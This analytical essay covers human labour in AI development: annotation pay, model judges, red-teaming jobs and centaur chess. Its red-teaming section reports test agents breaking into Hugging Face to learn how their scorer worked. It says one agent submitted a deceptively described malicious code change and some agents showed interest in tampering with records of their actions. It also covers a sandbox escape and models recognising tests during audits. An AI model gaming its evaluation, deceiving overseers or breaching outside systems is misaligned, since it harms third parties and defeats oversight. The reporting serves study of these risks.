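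Developers sometimes want rubrics only for questions that their model gets wrong, which people in the trade call "stumpers". These are hard to find because models fail in unexpected places. A model may solve an advanced physics problem but advise a traveller to change between two railway lines that don't connect.

The most elaborate task, which Mercor calls world-building, is to create a workplace where an agent can practise. A team of lawyers, consultants or bankers gets its own email, calendar and chat accounts, acts as a real team, and produces a hundred or more documents about, for example, a fictional mining company considering a move into data centres. A second team uses these documents to set tasks that the agent fails, then writes the solutions and rubrics. One worker recalled working several 16-hour days in a row on the files. Programmers may build part of the setting, since Mercor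 has bought Deeptune, a start-up that makes imitations of workplace software such as Slack and Salesforce.

The $15 and $150 hourly rates describe different people, so the gap between them doesn't show that annotators move up to better-paid work. The $150 rate is for sought-after specialists, and typical earnings are much lower. Human Resources Director cites a New York Times figure of more than $4 million a day for Mercor's 30,000 or so contractors, which is roughly $130 each, or about three hours' work at $45. These figures also leave out the low-paid workers overseas who did much of the early image tagging. To see whether pay for one task is falling, we would need several years of figures for that task in the same country.

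### When models became the cheaper labellers

Gilardi and colleagues published an early test of whether ChatGPT could replace crowd workers. Both sorted 6,183 tweets and news articles by relevance, topic, the writer's stance and similar categories. ChatGPT worked from instructions without examples, and its accuracy was on average about 25 percentage points higher than the crowd workers'. It cost less than $0.003 a label, about a thirtieth of the price on Mechanical Turk.

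ChatGPT's labels also agreed with one another more often than labels from different crowd workers or trained annotators did. This agreement doesn't show that the labels were accurate, because a model that always makes the same mistake is perfectly consistent. Crowd workers are also an easy standard to beat, since platforms pay them by the item and give them little training.

By then, developers had also begun to train models on AI feedback. In December 2022 Anthropic described Constitutional AI, in which a model compared pairs of answers against a short list of written principles. The model's choices replaced human labels of which answer was less harmful, though people still labeled answers for helpfulness. People also wrote the principles, which was a much smaller job than reading harmful answers one by one.

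Model judges are now very cheap. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) compared seven language models with eight decision models, a new kind of model that returns a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. The table compares their costs with those from 2023.

| Judge | Task | Cost per 1,000 judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, 2023 | Labelling a short text | about $90 |
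| ChatGPT, 2023 | Labelling a short text | less than $3 |
| GPT-4o | Comparing two answers | $7.31 |
| Median language model of 2026 | Comparing two answers | $1.50 |
| Median decision model of 2026 | Comparing two answers | $0.04 |

Comparing two answers takes more reading than labelling a tweet, so the first two rows are not strictly comparable with the rest. At $15 an hour and five minutes per comparison, 1,000 comparisons would cost $1,250 in wages. Nobody can live on wages low enough to compete with $1.50, so human graders will keep this work only where their judgement is better than a model's, or at least different.

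According to a review of earlier studies in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026), models match or beat crowd workers on fairly objective tasks, such as picking out the names in a text, but struggle in specialised fields, where the right label depends on technical vocabulary or subtle context. Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan and colleagues (2025) also reached a mixed conclusion in their comparison of annotation methods, *Are chatbots reliable text annotators? Sometimes*.

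Larger models don't always label data better. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 models on labelling hate speech in Bangla, a task on which people also find it hard to agree. The models' labels were biased and unstable, and smaller models better suited to the task were often more consistent than larger ones. Annotators who know a language that developers have neglected may therefore keep their value for longer than equally skilled English speakers.

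An average score can hide important failures. If 50 of 1,000 letters are complaints, a model that never recognises a complaint can still be 95 per cent accurate. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), which examines model annotators in social science, recommends measuring the errors for each category on a gold sample, a set of items with trusted labels. People still have to label that sample, but it takes far fewer of them than labelling the whole dataset. For a dataset of a million items, a gold sample of 500 is only one item in 2,000.

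### What model judges still get wrong

Lukassen and colleagues measured bias with an existing set of tests called CALM. They asked each judge to choose between two answers, changed something that shouldn't affect the choice, and asked again. A judge may change its verdict even when the prompt is identical, so they subtracted those cases. For example, if a judge repeats 97 of 100 verdicts on identical prompts but only 76 when the two answers swap places, its bias is 97 − 76 = 21.

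Swapping the order of the two answers changed 37 per cent of verdicts for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 per cent for GPT-4o, the older judges. For five language models from 2026, it changed at most 6 per cent, so one well-known reason for distrusting model judges has almost disappeared. On a broad mix of user questions, the newer models also chose the answer that the dataset marked as better 72 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 56 and 65 per cent for the older two.

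Emotional language still strongly affects models' verdicts. For a typical decision model, rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone cut accuracy from 99 to 42 per cent. Tone affected the newer language models at least as much as the older ones. Some of the changed verdicts may be reasonable, because an emotional rewrite can make an answer less clear. Lukassen and colleagues point out that only human judgements of the same answers could settle this.

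A cheap judge can also have a weakness that newer language models had overcome. In one test, the prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse answer. The language model Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 more verdicts per 100 than expected by chance, while two decision models built on it changed 26 and 27 more.

A developer could use one judge to catch another's mistakes if the two made different ones. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this with two decision models, three language models and 5,003 rubric judgements that people had already made. On the errors about which one decision model, Jev, was most confident, 96 per cent of the language models' verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with about 50 per cent if the errors had been independent. Sending the decision model's uncertain cases to a language model improved on the best single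 judge by at most 2.7 percentage points.

Human raters are not always more accurate than model judges. For six sets of material, several people had rated each item, so Rao and Callison-Burch could compare each rater with the average of the others. The table shows how often a single rater gave exactly the same grade as the others, and how often the best model judge matched the human average.

| Material | Human rater | Best model judge |
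|---|---|---|
| Essays by language learners | 51.4% | 51.0% |
| Single turns in a conversation | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| Whole conversations | 64.9% | 56.9% |
| Long answers to questions | 55.4% | 71.7% |
| Replies in chats about a topic | 61.7% | 69.4% |
| Replies in chats with a persona | 72.6% | 60.6% |

The best model did better than the human rater on three sets, clearly worse on two and about equally well on the essays. These results overstate the models' performance, because each row shows whichever of seven setups did best. The three language models matched the human grade on only 14 to 30 per cent of essay judgements. The models' biggest win, on the long answers, is also less impressive than it looks, because a rule that checked only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer scored 68.1 per cent.

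Taking a vote among several models doesn't remove a bias they share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), model judges' ratings of how wordy a text was correlated with its length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human raters. People evidently consider more than length when they judge wordiness. Model judges may also favour answers from their own model family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that judges using rubrics do this.

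A human grader can therefore add something that a second model can't, even if she is no more accurate than the models, as long as her mistakes are unrelated to theirs. But the developer has to decide which answers she should see. A decision model's own uncertainty helps, since in most of Lukassen and colleagues' tests an irrelevant change reversed 30 per cent of its least certain verdicts and only 3 per cent of its most certain ones. Emotional tone reversed even confident verdicts, however, so she would miss many of those errors if she checked only the uncertain cases. She would have to check a random sample as well.

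### Why code and mathematics need no human grader

Some answers need no judge at all. Suppose the task is to write a function that calculates refunds. The person who sets the task also writes ten tests, one of which is that a customer who cancels halfway through a £480 year should get £240 back. Training could then go like this:

1. The model writes 16 versions of the function.
2. A program runs every version on the ten tests.
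3. Versions that pass all the tests get a reward of 1, and the others get 0.
4. The training procedure makes the model more likely to write code like the versions that passed.

In mathematics, a program can compare the model's final answer with the known one, or a proof checker such as Lean can verify each step of a proof.

With 10,000 tasks and 16 attempts at each, there are 160,000 answers to grade. At five minutes an answer, human graders would need more than 13,000 hours, and the developer would need graders again for the next round of training. When a program does the grading, the human work grows with the number of tasks instead of the number of answers.

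Dzieza traces the demand for professionals to this difference. More than a year before the report, people in the industry had begun to worry that progress would stall, because chatbots trained on human ratings sounded clever but were still unreliable. Software was the exception, because a model could learn by trial and error from whether its code ran. No such test exists for financial analysis or advertising copy, so developers tried to create one by paying professionals billions of dollars to write down what good work looks like.

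A rubric lets a model judge apply one expert's standards to all 160,000 answers. The expert spends a few hours on each task and never sees most of the answers. But her rubric is less dependable than a set of software tests, because a person or a model has to interpret it. It is easy to check whether a reply "names the right policy clause", but a judge may still mark down a correct reply as unhelpful because its tone is angry.

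Automatic tests have gaps too. A refund function can pass ten tests but fail in a case nobody thought to test, such as a customer who cancels on 29 February. Thinking of such cases takes skill, but one person who is good at it can replace many people who read code.

### Companies that cut and hire at the same time

In September 2025, Elon Musk's xAI cut about 500 generalist annotators while looking for specialists. Of the recent layoffs, this one best fits the idea that annotation work is shifting to people with more expertise.

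Mercor sells access to such people. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) noted in October 2025 that the company was valued at $10 billion, two years after its founding. By July 2026, Mercor was reportedly discussing a $20 billion valuation with investors. It has recently advertised for a physicist who specialises in general relativity and a physician with experience of primary care in Rwanda. Handshake, a recruitment company that also moved into training data, increased its annualised revenue from $550 million at the start of 2026 to over $1 billion in April. Dzieza found an advertisement for an expert in the humour of young North American teenagers who could explain the jokes in clear, logical language.

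Scale AI's layoffs are harder to interpret. In July 2025 the company laid off about 200 employees (14 per cent of its staff) and 500 contractors, as Jackson (2025) reported in *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment*. GovTech quotes a memo in which the interim chief executive, Jason Droege, admitted that the company had expanded its generative AI capacity too quickly. He merged 16 teams into five, including one for experts. Meta had also just bought nearly half of Scale AI, and several customers, including Meta's competitors, had paused their business with it. The layoffs may have had more to do with those customers than with automation.

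In early December 2026 Scale AI cut dozens of jobs from its frontier data team, according to a Business Insider report summarised in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026). The team refines and evaluates models for leading developers, so if annotation were simply shifting to specialists, it should have been among the last to shrink. A spokesman said Scale AI was still investing in frontier data and was restructuring the team to serve its customers better.

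Faisal suggests that the largest developers are doing more of the work themselves. Scale AI has also been shifting towards building AI systems for businesses and governments. Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, wrote in July that this business was on course to overtake data within 18 months. The employees laid off in December were also permanent staff, who may have managed experts instead of writing rubrics themselves, so these cuts are weak evidence about demand for the experts.

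Some developers use their own staff to label data. Meta, for example, drafted elite engineers into labelling data in a unit of 6,500 people that some of them call "the gulag", according to *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reporting by WIRED. Meta presumably thinks their knowledge improves the data, or it would have hired cheaper people. Engineers who label data aren't included in any count of annotators, so layoffs at data companies can make the decline of annotation look steeper than it is.

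IBTimes UK's *'Watching Really Smart People'* (2026) reports that Meta also tried to collect training data from its staff, but paused the programme in June 2026 after employees raised privacy objections. If records of ordinary work prove good enough for training, developers could train models on experts' work without hiring them as annotators.

### Work that stops without notice

Two days after Katya began her first project, Mercor paused it. A few days later, a supervisor told the workers it was cancelled. She had been saving the money for the first and last month's rent on a flat. On her second project, new tasks appeared at short notice, and everyone dropped what they were doing to claim some before none were left. Her third project was almost the same as the first, except that she also had to find questions that the model failed, in the same amount of time and for $8 an hour less.

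Nearly all the workers Dzieza interviewed described projects whose requirements grew while the time and pay shrank. A retail specialist was first given 8 hours for each task, then 5, then 3.5. Chris, who used to write for a television programme, was so afraid of losing his place that he switched off the time-tracking software and finished his tasks unpaid. Dzieza also reports that when one worker asked how long a new batch of tasks would last, a colleague wanted to know too, to decide whether to sleep.

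The union survey found similar insecurity among people on lower pay. About two-thirds of the respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 per cent spent more than eight. Only 30 per cent received any pay for this time. Someone who works the median 29 paid hours at $15 an hour and waits another eight hours unpaid averages $11.76 an hour over the full 37 hours. A quarter of the respondents relied on public assistance, and 87 per cent regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Unhappy workers may have been more willing to answer a union's questions, so the true figures could be somewhat better.

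Bad pay and conditions don't prove that the skill is becoming obsolete. Handshake's job site for people early in their careers had over 16 per cent fewer advertisements in August 2025 than a year before, and each attracted 26 per cent more applications. When so many graduates are looking for jobs, a data company can offer less for annotation even if it needs the work as much as ever.

Pressure on annotators can also make the data worse. The retail specialist eventually asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her questions so that the two chatbots would fail to answer them. She then had another chatbot make the result sound more human. Data companies forbid this because they sell verified human expertise. If many annotators do it, developers are paying expert rates for text that a model wrote, and it becomes hard to tell how much the experts still contribute.

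### Rarer experts, or experts used up?

The growth of companies like Mercor could mean that annotation requires increasingly rare expertise, so people who know enough can stay ahead of the models. It could also mean that developers need each expert only until their models have learned what she knows. Data companies describe their product in ways that fit the second possibility. According to Business Report's *How today's AI trainers could be tomorrow's displaced workers*, Mercor's experts break their jobs down into steps that models can learn from. Fenkell (2026), writing for Scale AI in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, says that training data contains the expertise of the people who made it.

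Carolina Perez Sands, a speech and language pathologist who trained models for Mercor in Portuguese and creative writing, said her corrections became unnecessary within about a week because the model had absorbed them. This is the shortest reported lifetime for an annotator's contribution, but it is one person's impression, repeated in *Human Resources Director* from a *Wall Street Journal* podcast. It also applies only to particular corrections, and she could presumably still spot any new mistakes the model made in Portuguese.

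Katya's experience suggests that both explanations are partly right. Her third project called for the same knowledge of writing as her first, so developers still needed it. But this time only the questions that the model failed were usable. If a model fails a fraction f of an expert's questions, she has to write 1/f questions on average to get a usable one. If each question takes her half an hour, a usable one takes an average of 1 hour and 40 minutes when the model fails 30 per cent of them, and 10 hours when it fails only 5 per cent.

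A second expert with rarer knowledge might still defeat the improved model with 20 per cent of her questions, and so find a usable one every two and a half hours. The developer could pay her four times the first expert's hourly rate for the same price per question. Better models thus give developers a reason to pay more for rare knowledge and less for common knowledge. The rarer expert's advantage is temporary too, unless she can keep finding new weaknesses. Stumpers should also take longer to find as models improve, yet Mercor kept giving the retail specialist less time, which may explain why she turned to chatbots.

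Human Resources Director points out that data companies need models to improve, or customers will stop paying, but also to remain imperfect enough that customers come back. A company can prosper like this for years with a constantly changing workforce. Mercor's payroll would look the same whether 30,000 experts stayed for a decade or 30,000 new ones replaced them every three months. To tell the difference, we'd need to know how often Mercor rehires the same person for the same subject, and at what pay rate.

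The interviews suggest rapid turnover, though people with steady, well-paid work had less reason to talk to a reporter. How much turnover hurts an expert depends on what other work she can do. A physicist who spends a month writing questions about relativity can go back to physics. But in the union survey, 52 per cent of respondents believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36 per cent believed they were training it to replace their own. Chris lost his regular television work at a company that turned out to be drafting new episodes with ChatGPT. He was later invited to write a science fiction script for a large AI company.

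## How much of red-teaming can models do, and what are people still hired for?

Suppose the insurer wants customers to chat with its model directly. Before the launch, a red team must decide what counts as harm, such as talking a customer out of a valid claim. It then writes test conversations, runs thousands of them, judges the replies and tries to explain any unexpected failures. Models are much better at some of these tasks than at others.

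The term "red-teaming" is used rather loosely, so a company that says it red-teamed a chatbot may have hired forty experts or left a program running overnight. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, questioned what companies and regulators mean by the term and warned that offering red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to security theatre.

### When crowd workers did most of it

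*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic paid 324 American crowd workers to make its chatbots behave badly. At each turn of a conversation, workers saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, and at the end they rated their success from 0 to 4. The team deliberately left "harmful" undefined, so the workers decided what counted as harm, wrote the tests, ran them and judged the results.

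Most of the workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so those who finished two sets an hour made at least $15 an hour. About 50 workers produced roughly 80 per cent of the 38,961 attacks. They averaged over 600 each, compared with fewer than 30 for the rest, though the difference may reflect persistence more than skill.

The workers also made their own task harder. Anthropic used their choices to train a reward model for harmlessness, then used that model to train new chatbots. Larger versions of these chatbots were harder to attack, while size made no difference for chatbots without this training.

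Researchers had tried replacing the crowd with models earlier that year. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), the large model Gopher wrote the test messages, a chatbot version of Gopher replied, and a smaller model classified the replies as offensive or not. But the smaller model was trained on conversations in which crowd workers tried to provoke other chatbots, so people had still defined what counted as offensive.

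The work now divides roughly like this at the leading developers:

| Task | Anthropic's crowd experiment, 2022 | Leading developers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what counts as harm | Crowd workers | Staff and subject experts |
| Writing test cases | Crowd workers | Models, often from scenarios that people wrote, and outside testers |
| Running the tests | Crowd workers | Models |
| Judging the results | Crowd workers | Models, with experts for specialised subjects |
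| Explaining a surprising failure | Researchers | Researchers, who leave most of the reading to models |

### Deciding what counts as harm

Anthropic's main broad test of a new model's behaviour begins with about 1,150 scenarios that people wrote by hand, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method. The test scores the model on roughly 30 aspects of behaviour, including safety and honesty.

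*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) explains that Microsoft's red team wanted people to identify new kinds of harm because ready-made safety tests measure only harms somebody has already defined. When models became more persuasive, for example, the team had to consider how a scammer might use them. It also worked with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for testing how chatbots respond to users in distress, such as someone who has lost a relative or is thinking of self-harm.

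Microsoft also argues that human testers are needed for their knowledge of other cultures, but its own evidence is mixed. Its team tested Phi-3.5, a family of small models, in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The later stages of training had used only English, yet the models' refusals carried over to the other languages surprisingly well. That weakens the case for hiring testers just because they speak a widely used language. As in annotation, the case is stronger for neglected languages, and for places where people have different ideas of what is harmful.

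A model could probably draft a decent list of harms for the insurer. Someone at the insurer would still have to decide whether it is worse to discourage valid claims or to encourage hopeless ones, and defend that decision to customers. So people may keep this task because they are responsible for the outcome, even if models become just as good at it. But it doesn't create many jobs, since one person spending half an hour on each scenario could write 1,150 of them in about 14 weeks.

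### Writing and running the tests

Anthropic's audit turns its scenarios into 2,300 sessions for each model. A second model, called the investigator, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the tested model tries to use. It can also rewind the conversation and try something else. A third model scores each session.

Red teams need so many sessions partly because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose the insurer's chatbot gives a harmful reply in one conversation out of 1,000. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing this at least once, the red team needs

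ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000 conversations.

At Anthropic's 2022 rates, crowd workers would have cost $4,500 to $5,700 for this one failure in one version of the chatbot. Microsoft's team had the same problem as the number of products grew, so it built PyRIT, a program that generates variations of a test, runs them and scores the replies.

OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape the sealed-off environment in which it trains other models, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The Japanese news article reports on *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement OpenAI published on 18 November 2026 about how it controls new models. If the newest model is always the best available tester, a human tester's advantage could disappear with any release.

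Some weaknesses appear outside tests. On 20 September, an agent working on a search task in training reached an outside chatbot because of a mistake in the network settings. 日本時事新聞 reports that automatic monitoring noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work continued for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two more barriers. It can now cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but someone still has to decide to give that order.

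Anthropic also still uses people. One of its 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, has sections on external red-teaming and a live bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic lists both under the risk that hidden instructions could mislead an agent. It pays for both human and automated testing, which suggests that each finds something the other misses, but measuring what people add would require counting the serious flaws that only they found.

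### Judging the results

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a model could reliably recognise hate speech or explicit sexual content. Models were less reliable at judging content about medicine, cybersecurity, or chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so the team brought in experts.

That was in January 2025, and cybersecurity has changed a great deal since. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports that its Astra model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. A suspected software flaw is also fairly easy to check, because a program can test it on a copy of the software. Nobody can safely test whether a chatbot's answer would help someone build a biological weapon. A biologist's judgement should therefore stay valuable longer than that of a security specialist who mainly confirms flaws.

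People also have to interpret the scores. In a test of influence campaigns, a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 trained only to be helpful scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. But Anthropic called the result inconclusive, because the test appeared too easy to measure further progress and the people the model was trying to influence were simulated.

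A harder problem is that models increasingly recognise tests. According to Anthropic's own system card, a judge model found internal signs in 43 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts that the tested model was treating the situation as a test and that this affected something it did, compared with 32 per cent for the earlier Claude Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little idea of how far this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

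A model's awareness of being tested could make an audit greatly understate misbehaviour. Suppose a model never misbehaves in the 43 per cent of audit conversations that it treats as tests, but misbehaves in 2 per cent of the others. The audit would find misbehaviour in 1.14 per cent of conversations (0.57 × 2), a little over half the rate in real use. If the model behaves equally well in both kinds of conversation, its awareness doesn't distort the result.

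One way to find out would be to run the same scenarios with and without clues that they are tests. Models can run the scenarios, but people may still need to notice the problem and design a fair comparison, given how badly models did when METR asked them to design evaluations.

### Investigating the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate what the agents did and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the best available account of how people and models share this kind of work.

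Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even if they averaged only 2 million, they would total 2.6 billion tokens, or about 2 billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 130,000 hours to finish them, or about 65 years of full-time work.

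The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed other agents. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. OpenAI provided the computing for the investigation free. It was worth about $400,000, or about $22,000 per investigator per day on site.

The people steered the analysis and tried to check it. They read selected passages, questioned nine OpenAI researchers and asked for more data when they noticed gaps. OpenAI invited them back twice, and they revised their report substantially each time.

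They concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test's automatic scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. Their written reasoning showed that they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway, and that they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task.

The analysis agents made some serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. In one episode, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description. One analysis agent failed to make clear that this was deceptive. Another suggested that it might be less worrying than it looked because the other agents on the message board had approved it, even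 though those agents were accomplices.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also a suspect, because about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were running it. METR's team didn't notice it lying in its analysis but couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

Even counting the agents that showed an interest in tampering with the records of their actions required human judgement, because someone had to decide which definition was fair. The final automatic search found a clear interest in at least 20 per cent of the agents. Earlier searches with looser criteria had put the figure at around 50 per cent.

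Models did most of the reading and much of the first interpretation in this investigation. METR's team believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors and written more useful reports. They also write that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible without AI in the time they had. We can't calculate how much the humans added, because nobody had the agents produce a final report alone and compared it with the team's.

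Some of the agents' weaknesses may be temporary. Better prompts helped somewhat, and OpenAI has since released a stronger model. Independence is harder to automate. If OpenAI had published its own model's investigation of the attack, outsiders would have had little reason to trust the findings, even if they were accurate.

Work of this kind may become more common. METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Kovacs reports for SecurityWeek that Irregular, a security firm whose tests led to similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, has begun to publish detailed explanations of what went wrong. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that it was bringing in assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

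Models are moving into this work too. Another of Anthropic's 2026 system cards includes "autonomous follow-up investigations" as part of its automated audit.

### Who gets hired, and for how much

No public data series seems to count AI red-teaming jobs over time. The closest is a count of openings in a related job, catching employees and other insiders who might leak or steal a company's secrets. Revelio Labs, which analyses job advertisements, found 33 such openings at Anthropic in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and 9 in 2024. OpenAI's rose from 9 to 22 in a year, according to the same Chinese article that reports the Anthropic figures, 虎嗅网's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026). The figures show that companies at the forefront of automation still want human investigators, but they don't count red-teamers.

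In July 2026 Anthropic was advertising for analysts to stop its models from helping people build weapons or commit crimes. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm*, reports that the jobs required no coding, but applicants needed expertise in subjects such as biology or explosives and the ability to think like an attacker. These analysts enforce Anthropic's rules instead of testing new models, but they need much the same knowledge as red-teamers.

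Other employers are hiring people to automate the work. In *Principal Attack Engineer, AI/LLM* (2026), the security company Horizon3.ai advertises for someone who can find new ways to attack AI systems and build them into a product that tests customers' systems automatically. If the engineer does this well, those customers will have less need for their own testers. In *Audit, Security GRC* (2026), an advertisement for a security auditor, Anthropic describes a team that aims to have Claude test the company's security controls continuously, with people in the loop.

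METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said in August that it could raise the money to become several times larger, but that there weren't enough suitable researchers. METR had 35 staff at the time, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report.

| Job | Employer | Advertised | Yearly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst for weapons and other harms | Anthropic | July 2026 | mid to upper $200,000s |
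| Principal attack engineer | Horizon3.ai | October 2026 | $238,000–280,000 |
| Security auditor | Anthropic | October 2026 | $255,000–270,000 |
| Best-paid open position | METR | August 2026 | up to $503,000 |
| Senior prompt engineer | UK AI Safety Institute | July 2024 | £65,000–135,000 |

The British job involved testing models, so it was closer to red-teaming than its title suggests. It paid much less than the American jobs, but one advertisement from 2024 is too little evidence to compare government pay with industry pay.

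The best-paid of Anthropic's crowd workers in 2022 received $20 an hour, or about $40,000 for a full-time year. The principal attack engineer's minimum salary is about six times that. As with annotators, the gap doesn't mean pay for the same work has risen. The crowd workers needed no special knowledge and are probably not the people who now get these jobs. Provoking a chatbot in ordinary conversation may have lost most of its market value while employers compete for a small number of experts.

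There is still some demand for creative people without technical training. July AI's *AI Red Teamer*, for example, is an advertisement for writers, storytellers and "creative thinkers". A single advertisement doesn't show how long such jobs last or whether the pay for them is falling.

### Bug bounties when models can find the bugs

A bug bounty typically pays only the first person to report a flaw, so bounty hunters compete with automated searches. Anthropic now offers to look for flaws in open-source software if its maintainers sign up. The company lists this service on the page for its *Frontier Red Team*, the group that tests the limits of its models.

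If a bug hunter finds 10 flaws a year and earns $1,000 for each, she makes $10,000. If the software's owners run a model first and it finds 8 of those flaws, her income drops to $2,000. She could get back to 10 flaws and $10,000 by using a model to search five times as much software, provided the rate at which she finds flaws the owners missed stays the same. That works only until other hunters do the same and compete with her for those flaws.

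Cheap searches can also produce many false alarms. If only one in ten reports is correct and each takes an hour to check, a company spends ten hours checking reports for every real flaw it finds. It might then pay less for reports and more for people who can check them, at least until models do the checking too.

To measure how the value of bounty hunters' skills has changed, we would need several years of payments for flaws of similar severity and a record of how much of each search a model did. Total payouts wouldn't be enough, since they could rise even if hunters' own skills had become almost worthless. Anthropic's live bounty has the same problem, because it pays whoever reports a flaw, even if a model found it.

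## How long do people keep adding to what a model does alone?

Researchers can measure how long people keep adding value only by testing each new generation of models, both alone and with a person, and comparing the results over time. Chess comes closest to having such a record, because people have played alongside chess programs since 1998 while the programs kept improving.

### Chess teams after Deep Blue

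IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The next year, Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which each player consults a program during the game (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026, *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*). Freestyle chess let teams use any mix of people, programs and computers. Players call a team of people and machines a centaur.

The popular version of the story rests on one freestyle chess tournament in 2005. Three grandmasters with computer help reached the final rounds, along with an unknown team, ZackS, which won, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament*. The winners were amateurs skilled at using chess software. Kasparov concluded that "Weak human plus machine plus better process was superior to a strong computer alone", a line that *Effective Generative AI* (2024) quotes in support of human-machine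 teams in general.

*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* offers stronger evidence than a single tournament win because it covers all eight tournaments in the series, which ran until 2008. It compares 850 performances by centaurs (humans playing with programs) with 849 by programs alone in the same years, using a later program, Stockfish 4, to judge the moves. Centaurs gave 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choices. Their average error was slightly larger than the programs', though many of those programs had more time to calculate.

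The best direct test was a chess tournament described in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014). Before each round, its 30 entrants could choose whether to take part in the game or leave it to a program. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs (people playing with a program's help) had played 96 games against programs alone, winning 24, drawing 59 and losing 13, for 55.7 per cent of the points. They had the white pieces, and so the first move, in 54 of those games, and their share drops to about 54.4 per cent if both colours are given equal weight. Over 96 games, luck could easily shift the score by 3 percentage points in either direction, so the result suggests that people still added something but is not conclusive.

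Some of the lead may also have come from extra computing power, since centaurs could run several programs on several machines. One privately built program on very powerful hardware tied with them, winning 4 games, losing 4 and drawing 22. The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) reports that a team led by Anson Williams still won the event.

There are few results after that. Ozymandias (2019), a pseudonymous writer on a centaur chess forum, could list only three sponsored tournaments worth mentioning in the previous decade. A program playing alone won the last of them, in 2017, and the best centaur came third. People were probably still adding something 17 years after Deep Blue's victory, but centaurs and programs have played each other too rarely since then for us to say confidently when the centaurs' advantage ended.

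### Fewer and fewer wins

Correspondence chess offers a longer series of results. Players have days for each move and may use any program, so every serious entrant is now a centaur. Jon Edwards, who won the world championship that ended in 2022, gives some of the older results in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. The newer ones come from The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), Nickel's *Not all draws are the same* (2025) and Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026).

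| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| 5th world championship, 1960s | The winner had 12 more wins than losses |
| North American Invitational, 1996 | The winner had 9 more wins than losses |
| 32nd world final, 2020–2022 | The winner had 2 more wins than losses |
| Many tournaments in 2025 | About 98 per cent of games drawn |
| 34th world final, up to August 2026 | 54 per cent of games finished, all drawn |

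Even the two wins in the 32nd final overstate the champion's edge over the other players. One came from an opponent's clerical error, and the other was against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Another player had the only ordinary win in the remaining 120 games.

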